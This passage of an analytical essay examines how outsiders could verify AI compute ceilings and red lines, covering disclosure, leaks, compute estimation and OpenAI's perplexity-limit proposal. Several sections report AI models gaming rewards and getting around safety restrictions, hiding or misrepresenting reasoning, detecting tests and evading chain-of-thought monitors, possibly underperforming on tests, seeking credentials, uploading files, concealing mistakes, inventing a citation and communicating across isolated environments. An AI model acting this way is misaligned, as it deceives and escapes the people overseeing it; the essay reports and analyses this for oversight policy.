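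A regulator that inspected every silent developer would visit three companies for each violator it found in the open case, and 19 in the secretive one. Most of the decline in the probability that a silent developer is a violator comes early, and the probability has already halved by the time a quarter of compliant developers have gone silent.

Actual disclosure of training compute looks more like the bottom row. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 11 of the 13 companies did not disclose the compute used in their final training run. If compliant developers are silent about that often, silence raises a 5% probability only to about 5.6%.

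The real prior is unknown, and there are too few frontier developers to measure these shares reliably. In a more open industry, some violators might also publish false figures to avoid standing out, which would make silence less informative than the example suggests. But publishing a false figure is risky, because an employee can contradict it and a court can treat it as fraud.

A change in one company's habits can also be more informative than the average. If a developer had published its compute figures for five years and stopped a month after a ban, a regulator would have good reason to ask why. Silence from a company that had never published them would not be a reason to ask.

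Each compliant developer has its own commercial reasons for withholding a figure. Withholding it can make a violator harder to spot, but the developer loses nothing when that happens, so it has little incentive to take the effect into account.

### What else could expose a breach

Other sources fill part of the gap left by developers publishing less. Outside researchers can estimate a model's compute, and independent reviewers such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, have examined developers' confidential records.

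The US government also has some access. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before public release. A company would have little reason to use that process for a model it never planned to release. The Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require developers to give the government detailed information on training and architecture, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Regulators could then check compliance with a compute limit even if the public never saw the figures.

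Scher and colleagues' treaty would keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities. Governments would look for hidden chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. These methods would not depend on publication, and the treaty's designers chose them because rival countries would not trust each other's reports.

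Such a system could catch a developer that published nothing, but Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also say that compute can be estimated confidently for only some existing models, because public data is lacking. For now, if a developer doesn't publish and no reviewer has access, the public depends mostly on estimates and on people inside the company.

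### Staff leaks

Leaks have already revealed some details that companies had not published. CNBC obtained PaLM 2's size from internal documents, and The Information reported Astra's recurrent depth before OpenAI discussed it.

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published a broader account, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Business Today, its main claim is that both companies have unreleased models that are far more capable than their public ones and that researchers have not found reliable ways to control. The models had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, even if that meant getting around safety restrictions. Some concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations of it. Some employees thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

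The companies' replies support parts of this account. Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* also quotes the company as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Neither company has announced a general halt, and Exame notes that OpenAI began offering another new model in ChatGPT the day before the report appeared.

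The story draws on more than two dozen sources, so it is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. But the accounts of it include no parameter counts, compute totals or design details. Inc. Russia points out that outsiders cannot yet assess how serious the danger is because the unreleased models' characteristics remain secret. A regulator could reasonably open an investigation because of the report, but could not use it to show that either company had crossed any of the four lines in the table.

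Staff have been more willing to give their names when stating opinions. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly supported the Sanders–Casar bill. Infobae reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to regulate the pace of AI. None of this required disclosing a company secret. After the Axios report, Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm.

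Counting on leaks to replace publication would be risky, because both may decline together. A company that wants to protect its methods will usually limit how many employees know them. There are 284 contributors on GPT-4's author list. If each had an independent 1% chance of telling a reporter about a breach, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. If only 20 people knew, it would fall to 18%. These numbers are illustrative, and colleagues influence each other's decisions, but a smaller group does make a leak less likely.

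Reporters also find it harder to check a leak when they have few published facts to compare it with. CNBC's figures for PaLM 2 were more believable because they fitted Google's own statements. A reporter who received a parameter count for GPT-6 Astra would have much less to test it against. Similarly, an engineer who sees only one part of a project, and does not know what other companies consider normal, may not realise that the project breaks a rule.

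Automation could reduce the number of witnesses further, because fewer people will see each step if AI agents do most of the work on a new model. A fully automated self-improvement project would be among the most serious breaches of the proposed lines, and it might involve very few people who could report it.

Secrecy can also lead to disclosure, when employees think the public ought to know something and see no other way to tell it. Legal protection makes speaking up less dangerous, and California already protects employees of frontier developers who report certain serious risks. Transformer calls for companies to guarantee such protection, especially for staff who report extreme risks or violations of the law. This guarantee would most help employees who already have evidence of a breach, and a company that divides its work among small, separate teams may have few such employees.

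## Estimating a secret model from outside

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute even when the developer does not disclose it. The research institute Epoch AI does this for its public database of more than 3,700 models. Its estimates give the approximate size of a training run, but they are often too imprecise to show whether it exceeded a particular compute limit. Epoch does not seem to have published estimates for the closed flagship models of 2026.

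### From parameters and tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, in the database's documentation, explains how the institute fills in missing figures. If the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, Epoch calculates the number of operations directly, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch prefers this method because it does not require guessing how fast the chips ran.

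This works for Llama 3.1 405B and most other models with detailed papers. For a closed flagship, outsiders usually know neither number.

### From chips and time

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run actually reaches. The chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

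For example, OpenAI said that training iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took as much computing as a single V100 chip does in roughly 2,500 days. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second at the precision OpenAI probably used. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

OpenAI has not published the equivalent facts for GPT-4, so the estimate depends on a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggesting that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100's top speed is 312 trillion operations a second, so 25,000 of them could have done at most 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. At a third of top speed they would have done 2.1 × 10^25, the figure Epoch AI gives for GPT-4. The estimate made from OpenAI's scaling chart within weeks of the launch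 was nearly 140 times higher.

Epoch AI estimated the resources used to train xAI's Grok 4 from what was known about Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. It estimated that the training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 246 million hours on H100 chips, at a cost of about $490 million. It put electricity use at 310 gigawatt-hours, about 240 times what GPT-3's training used.

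Those two figures for Grok 4 are not fully consistent. They imply that each chip ran at about 57% of its top speed, which is above the typical range. At 40%, the same chip hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A gap of this size is unsurprising, because the inputs are mostly public statements by xAI, and Epoch says these are often vague.

### From test scores

If outsiders know nothing useful about the parameters, data or chips, they can still test the model. Epoch AI turns test scores into a compute estimate in four steps:

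1. Collect the scores of models whose training compute is known.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the secret model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the answers from all the tests.

The institute tested the method on models whose compute was known, hiding each figure and estimating it from the model's scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For the largest Llama 3 model, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was too high by a factor of 4.6.

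Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP), GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) and GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25) from their test scores. The figure for GPT-4.5 may be too low. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch puts the cost of pretraining GPT-4.5 at around $200 million. At Grok 4's average cost per operation, that would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly three times the estimate from test scores.

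Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because these models do a lot of extra computing while they answer, and a high score may reflect that rather than a large training run. For OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it says only that training probably took more than 10^25 FLOP. Most flagship models since then have also been reasoning models, so the method, which was made for the most secretive developers, no longer works on their main products.

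### How wide the margins are

Epoch AI labels each record "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative". Each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The table shows what each label would mean for a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP.

| Label | True value is within | Estimate low enough to clear a model | Estimate high enough to show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | Below 3.3 × 10^26 | Above 3 × 10^27 |
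| Likely | 10 times either way | Below 10^26 | Above 10^28 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | Below 3.2 × 10^25 | Above 3.1 × 10^28 |

Even with the narrowest range, training Grok 4 could have taken between 1.7 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so outsiders could not tell whether it had stayed under the ceiling.

The documentation uses the GPT-4 estimate as an example of the Speculative category because it relies on secondhand reports. If the leak is right, only the utilisation and exact number of days are uncertain, and the true figure is between about 1.8 and 3.4 × 10^25. The much wider range allows for the leak being wrong. GPT-4 would still pass, since 31 times the estimate is 6.5 × 10^26.

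Some estimates are rated Speculative because the developer has been vague. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* mentions companies that report only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points, as OpenAI did with the number of training tokens for gpt-oss.

A lower ceiling would catch many more borderline cases. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it thought took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out, so a regulator with only these estimates would have had to investigate them.

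### The closed models of 2026

That list of 33 contains no model from 2026. In July 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, which was a year old, as the largest known training run. It also reported that the compute used for frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer should have completed a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth has slowed, or a developer has trained a larger model and outsiders don't know how large.

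Epoch AI has also projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The projection counts only announced models whose compute can be estimated, so it could turn out too high simply because developers disclose too little.

Epoch seems to have no training compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or Muse Spark. People have posted guesses of about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in the spring. Those guesses are based on how many chips a company of Anthropic's size could spare for one training run, not on facts about the model.

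OpenAI's count of more than 100,000 GPUs gives a firmer starting point for Astra, but the estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s. If 100,000 GB200s ran at 40% of top speed for as long as GPT-4's training run, they would perform about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and three more weeks would bring the total above 10^27.

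### Power and satellite images

A company's total computing capacity is easier to estimate than the computing used in any single training run, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. OpenAI has disclosed using about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing power by the electricity each installed chip needs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, but about 1,450 with its share of the server and other equipment. Newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI bought each year matched Nvidia's overall sales. This gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion that year gives 1.64 million. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at about 506,000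 from spending and 384,000 from power.

Anthropic has not disclosed its power use over time. For the end of 2025, Epoch relied mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in how its rival looked, so Epoch allowed for a larger error. Epoch also checked the figure against Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana that mainly or only Anthropic uses. The campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, which is consistent with Anthropic having more than a million H100 equivalents across all its sites.

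Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The last column shows how long each would need to reach 10^27 FLOP using a fifth of its chips, assuming 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Days to reach 10^27 FLOP with a fifth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 83 |
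| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 91 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 122 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 145 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 235 |

So all five could have exceeded such a ceiling within a year while using most of their chips for other things. This had only recently become possible. In autumn 2025 Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and that he did not expect one until 2027. He thought OpenAI had started 2025 with around 500,000 GPUs and that tying up about half of them for months would have been irresponsible. By the end of the year, 200,000 H100s would have been about a ninth of OpenAI's capacity.

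Satellite images help outsiders find the sites where such a run could take place. They show when a building is finished and how much cooling equipment surrounds it. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so the cooling gives a rough limit on how much power the site can use. A site with 200,000 H100s would draw about 290 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

The number of sites that could host a very large training run is growing quickly. According to Transformer, xAI's Colossus in Memphis was thought in 2025 to be the only single data centre large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the largest computing capacity at any one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers can also link several sites for one run, although this is less efficient. Images of a data centre's roof also don't show whether the chips inside are training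 a model or serving customers.

### A worked example from Anthropic's prospectus

A prospectus is more reliable than a leak because companies must give investors audited accounts before selling shares to the public. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that the company spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), the prospectus gave $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, so the outside estimate was only 7% too low.

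The figure was $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, 2026). To convert that into operations, we assume that Anthropic paid $2.50 an hour for each H100 or equivalent chip, and that each chip could do 10^15 operations a second but ran at 40% of that speed.

1. $8.95 billion ÷ $2.50 = 3.58 billion chip hours
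2. 3.58 billion hours × 3,600 = 1.29 × 10^13 chip seconds
3. 1.29 × 10^13 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP

The price is the least certain assumption. Denain and Wu (2026) use a range of $1.50 to $3.00 for similar calculations in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Price per chip hour | Compute bought for $8.95 billion | Share needed for one run of 10^27 FLOP | Cost of that run |
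|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 8.6 × 10^27 | 12% | $1.0 billion |
| $2.00 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 16% | $1.4 billion |
| $2.50 | 5.2 × 10^27 | 19% | $1.7 billion |
| $3.00 | 4.3 × 10^27 | 23% | $2.1 billion |

Anthropic probably paid less than $2.50 an hour per H100. At that price, $8.95 billion would have rented about 820,000 H100s around the clock for six months, but Epoch estimates that Anthropic already had the equivalent of 1.19 million at the start of the year. Spreading the money over 1.19 million chips gives about $1.73 an hour per chip and a total of 7.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The company uses many Google and Amazon chips, which tend to be cheaper than Nvidia's for the same work.

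On the other hand, 40% utilisation is too high for much of the work. Chips usually run well below that when serving customers or running small experiments, so Anthropic probably carried out fewer operations than the table shows. A single well-managed training run could still reach 40%, so the last two columns are more useful for setting an upper limit.

The $8.95 billion also covers far more than training. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides it into $2.38 billion for serving paying customers, an estimated $640 million at most for free access to Claude, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. At $2.50 an hour, $5.93 billion buys 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP, and a training run of 10^27 FLOP would use 29% of that compute.

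Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If Anthropic had spent the same share as OpenAI, its final runs in the half-year would have totaled about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At MiniMax's share and a price of $1.50, they would have totaled 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough to exceed the ceiling if it all went into one model.

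I think the lower figure is the better guess because OpenAI is the only frontier developer of the three, but a regulator could not base a case on it.

Anthropic's accounts would look the same whether it had trained one model with 10^27 FLOP, ten with 10^26 each, or none while running thousands of experiments. Tom's Hardware notes that the company treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Anthropic names its chip suppliers but not how much of its capacity comes from each. According to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had delayed the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month to guard against theft. This confirms that Anthropic planned a large run but does not reveal its size.

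Spending totals are better at ruling out very large training runs by small developers. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025. Even at $1.50 an hour and 40% utilisation, this would buy only 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so MiniMax could not have paid for a run of 10^27. The same calculation would have ruled out a run of that size by Anthropic in 2023, when it spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure. But in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI. A 10^27 run would have cost about 17% of that at $2.50 an hour, so the total could no longer rule one out.

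### Where the estimates break down

A developer could try to stay under a compute ceiling by splitting training into several runs. It might train a base model, stop, and later continue from the same weights under a new name. Epoch AI accounts for this by including a base model's training compute in the total for any model built on it. A legal ceiling would need a similar rule, and outsiders would have to know the developer's starting model, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not usually disclose.

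Heavy post-training causes a different problem because it changes how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Until recently, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to improve reasoning through much more post-training. Epoch AI estimates that this lets a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match what used to take $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is rough and varies between tests.

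OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at coding and other useful tasks. An estimate of its compute based on test scores would therefore have been too high. Estimates based on chip hours can also be too high. During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently, and Denain and Wu assume utilisation of at most 20% for this stage. On that assumption, applying the usual 40% to those hours would overstate the number of operations at least twofold.

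Better methods also make compute estimates too high, even without heavy post-training. Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because the model came out later than the ones used to fit the curves. Google had probably learned to get better performance from the same compute by then, so the curves would have overestimated the model's compute. Epoch AI could update the curves only if developers kept publishing the compute of new models.

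More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Transformer reports that observers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspected that xAI had made up for weaker methods by spending more. An outsider who assumed that the best model came from the largest training run would have picked the wrong company.

These gains also weaken the ceiling itself. If better training cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, a developer can use 10^26 FLOP to build a model as capable as one that would previously have needed 10^27. An accurate outside estimate would still show that the developer had complied.

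## What developers publish instead

Frontier developers now publish safety tests, accounts of incidents and estimates of how much of their own research AI does. Outsiders can read a great deal about how the closed flagship models of 2026 behave, but they can only guess how much computing went into them. The published documents contain very little about how the developers built the models. The main exception came in November 2026, when OpenAI published a measure of how well its models from GPT-3.5 onward predict text.

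### Inside a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its contents list has one heading on data and training and many more on dangerous abilities, the ways people or the models themselves could cause harm, and safeguards. The card also has a section on how OpenAI uses the models internally.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the training data for GPT-5.2 in one sentence. It lists public information from the internet, information from third parties, and material from users, trainers and researchers.

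OpenAI is much more specific about danger, which it rates against thresholds called High and Critical. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It rated Astra, but not Sol, High for AI self-improvement, a level none of its previously released models had reached.

OpenAI used five tests to assess self-improvement. It asked the models to:

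- work out from code and logs why past experiments at OpenAI had failed
- write small programs that run faster on an OpenAI chip
- cut the time needed to train a small language model
- improve an already trained model within a fixed budget of time and computing
- build models for machine-learning competitions

OpenAI also described how a model could abuse such work. It might alter test results or generate bad training data, which could pass for ordinary research and weaken the safety measures of later models. It might also obtain credentials or model weights, which it would need to break a ban on self-replication.

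The card includes outside testers' results, some of which disagree with OpenAI's. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found some gains and some losses. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute placed the new Astra at the frontier, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Readers who saw only OpenAI's biology results would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

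Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on the biology tests because it detected that it was being tested, though he offers this only as the explanation that best fits the mixed results.

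OpenAI's research gives some reason to keep using the tests. *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how someone will grade them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would fear. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The tests were useful for ranking models, but a model's score did not show how often it would misbehave. When OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card in September, it added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

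The form OpenAI filled in for the EU is sometimes more useful than a system card for learning how it built a model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. A regulator enforcing a compute ceiling that counted base-model training would therefore have no earlier run to add for Astra. But the summary also states that its answers about training data apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. If GPT-6.2 Astra is one of those, the public may never get a separate account of that model's training data.

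### Automated research and incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published two new kinds of disclosure in the same week. Anthropic's was the index in which it said Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. Scripps News reports that Claude had some part in 90% of the work. If both shares count the same work, people were still guiding Claude in about 64% of it. Anthropic also said that safety monitoring used 6% to 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task.

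OpenAI's self-improvement tests measure what a model can do on set tasks, while Anthropic's index estimates how much real work the company has handed over to AI. A company could keep people in charge of its research even if its model were able to run it. A regulator enforcing a rule against fully automated self-improvement would therefore need to know about both ability and use.

It would also need to know how much work nobody reviews, because the rule would forbid such work. Anthropic's 26% figure does not show that amount separately.

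OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months. Its models had sought credentials, uploaded files to the public internet, concealed mistakes, made up a citation and communicated between environments that OpenAI meant to keep isolated. The company also published a framework for tracking, investigating and reporting such incidents.

In these reports, the developer itself tells the public that its models did something they should not have done, so the breaches are close to self-revealing. Outsiders would still need details to judge whether an incident crossed a red line. For example, they would need to know what a model uploaded, because a model that uploads its own weights may be copying itself, while uploading a spreadsheet is probably just carelessness. OpenAI also decides which incidents to report.

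### What OpenAI measured

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wanted developers to share a measure of how good their models are after pretraining, and he released OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, while prompting and post-training draw them out, so developers should watch how well pretraining is going. Ordinary tests also become less useful as models improve. By the time of GPT-4, models had mostly mastered the tests of GPT-3's day, but developers can measure prediction in every generation.

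The measure is log-perplexity, the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

T is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gave three tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. Its log-perplexity would be (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3, or 1.03. Lower is better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 100% would score 0.

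Perplexity is e raised to this number. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI ran the measurement on part of its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data, so the models could not score well by memorising it. Hindustan Times notes that developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets. OpenAI had also used internal code for the scaling chart in the GPT-4 report.

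The table gives the published scores. The last two columns assume natural logarithms, the usual choice, and the typical probability is the geometric mean.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began resolving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
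| Range where Pachocki expects the next new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki associates these seemingly small differences with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it switched to the model that scored about 0.76, and that model began producing what he calls groundbreaking results. He thinks a similar jump could come in pretraining research as soon as 2027.

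According to thezvi, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Scores then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

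The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. He also says OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. The newer method tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, the chart would understate the progress since GPT-4.

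### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to exceed a limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models better. They would set a concrete milestone for this, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, and could move to the next limit once they reached it. He gives no figure or date for the first limit, but he expects models in the 0.68–0.70 range to be harder to audit and more aware of tests. He wants shared rules for evaluating those models before anyone uses them.

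In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". It also complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The decline in openness now affects developers too, because a company that slows down cannot easily tell whether its rivals have done the same.

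A perplexity limit would have two advantages over a compute ceiling. It would account for better pretraining methods, since a developer that learned to reach the same perplexity with half the compute would be just as close to the limit. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, preferred it to a compute ceiling for this reason. Developers could also often predict a breach. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final error soon after training began, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists.

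### Microsoft's figure

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, soon also reported a score, 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, measured on OpenAI's held-out code with OpenAI's permission. He said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies split text into tokens the same way, so readers can compare the scores directly.

Microsoft had already disclosed much more about what is apparently the same model. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days.

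That is enough to estimate the training compute of Microsoft's model. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s and runs at 40% of its top speed, the total is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, this would mean about 110 trillion training tokens, five times as many as Meta reported for Llama 4 Maverick, so the chips may have run at less than 40%. But even at 8%, they would have reached 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, so the model would almost certainly come under the bill's pause.

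Outsiders now have a perplexity score and a compute estimate for one recent large model. If OpenAI's methods are at least as efficient as Microsoft's, the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol may have taken no more compute to train than MAI-2 Base. The inference is weak because a model trained on a larger share of code would score better on code without being better overall.

### Weaknesses of the measure

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and it misses progress made outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach.

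The comparison problem comes partly from differences in how models split text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit on error per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total error of 800. A model that splits the file into 1,000 tokens has an error of 0.80 per token, while one that splits it into 1,300 has an error of 0.62 and breaks a limit that sets the minimum at 0.70.

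Suleyman suggests correcting for this by measuring bits per byte:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × tokens) / (bytes × ln 2)

Both models then score 0.29. Several OpenAI employees replied to Manheim's objection, saying that the adjustment was not hard and that they had made no specific proposal. Manheim thought a good-faith attempt at a common rule would not have left rivals to explain why it needed adjusting.

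Bits per byte does not solve the problem of different test data, which affects even OpenAI's comparisons with its own older models. Pachocki explains that performance on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on.

Omitting post-training is more serious. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models improved greatly, mostly through post-training and the move to reasoning models, while their perplexity hardly changed. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to let perplexity fall more than slightly below GPT-4's, OpenAI might have been able to release almost everything it built over the next three years without breaking the agreement.

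Nobody can say how much a given improvement means, because the lowest possible score is unknown. Some of the error comes from code that no model could predict, such as an arbitrary name a programmer chose. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed a quarter of the avoidable error if the unpredictable part were 0.3, and almost half if it were 0.6.

Scores also don't predict which abilities a model will have. Pachocki concedes that it was not clear beforehand what would appear at each level. Mowshowitz questions whether the lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics, since many parts of the models were improving at once. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a guess about where the danger begins.

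Commenting on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought developers could easily game a limit by making perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities they care about. Developers normally want the lowest perplexity they can get, but a limit would give them a reason to score badly on the chosen data. Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thought most other measures would be easier to game.

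Stein-Perlman also objected that developers would keep discovering better methods while they waited at the limit. If a rival then stole those methods, the pause would probably end suddenly. He would rather cap the compute developers may use, which would restrict experiments as well as finished models. But regulators would need the compute figures that most frontier developers withhold.

### What the scores could expose

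If developers adopted a minimum score of 0.70 on an agreed test, outsiders could immediately recognize a published score of 0.69 as a breach without knowing the parameter count, the number of tokens or the type of chip.

Perplexity scores are much less useful for checking the red lines already proposed. To calculate training compute from a score, outsiders would need the constants in OpenAI's scaling formula, which are unpublished and change as the company's methods improve. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model uses recurrent depth, can copy itself or would help someone make a weapon.

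A developer's pretraining scores could give an early warning of automated research. If AI systems began to find better pretraining methods on their own, the scores should fall unusually fast, and a regulator could ask why. But a larger computer would have the same effect, and only the developer knows how much each contributed. For 2026, the public has only Pachocki's statement that automation contributed less.

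According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chart also covers an internal model more advanced than GPT-6.2. Outsiders therefore learned before the model's release how far OpenAI had got, which they could not have done from the system cards of its public models.

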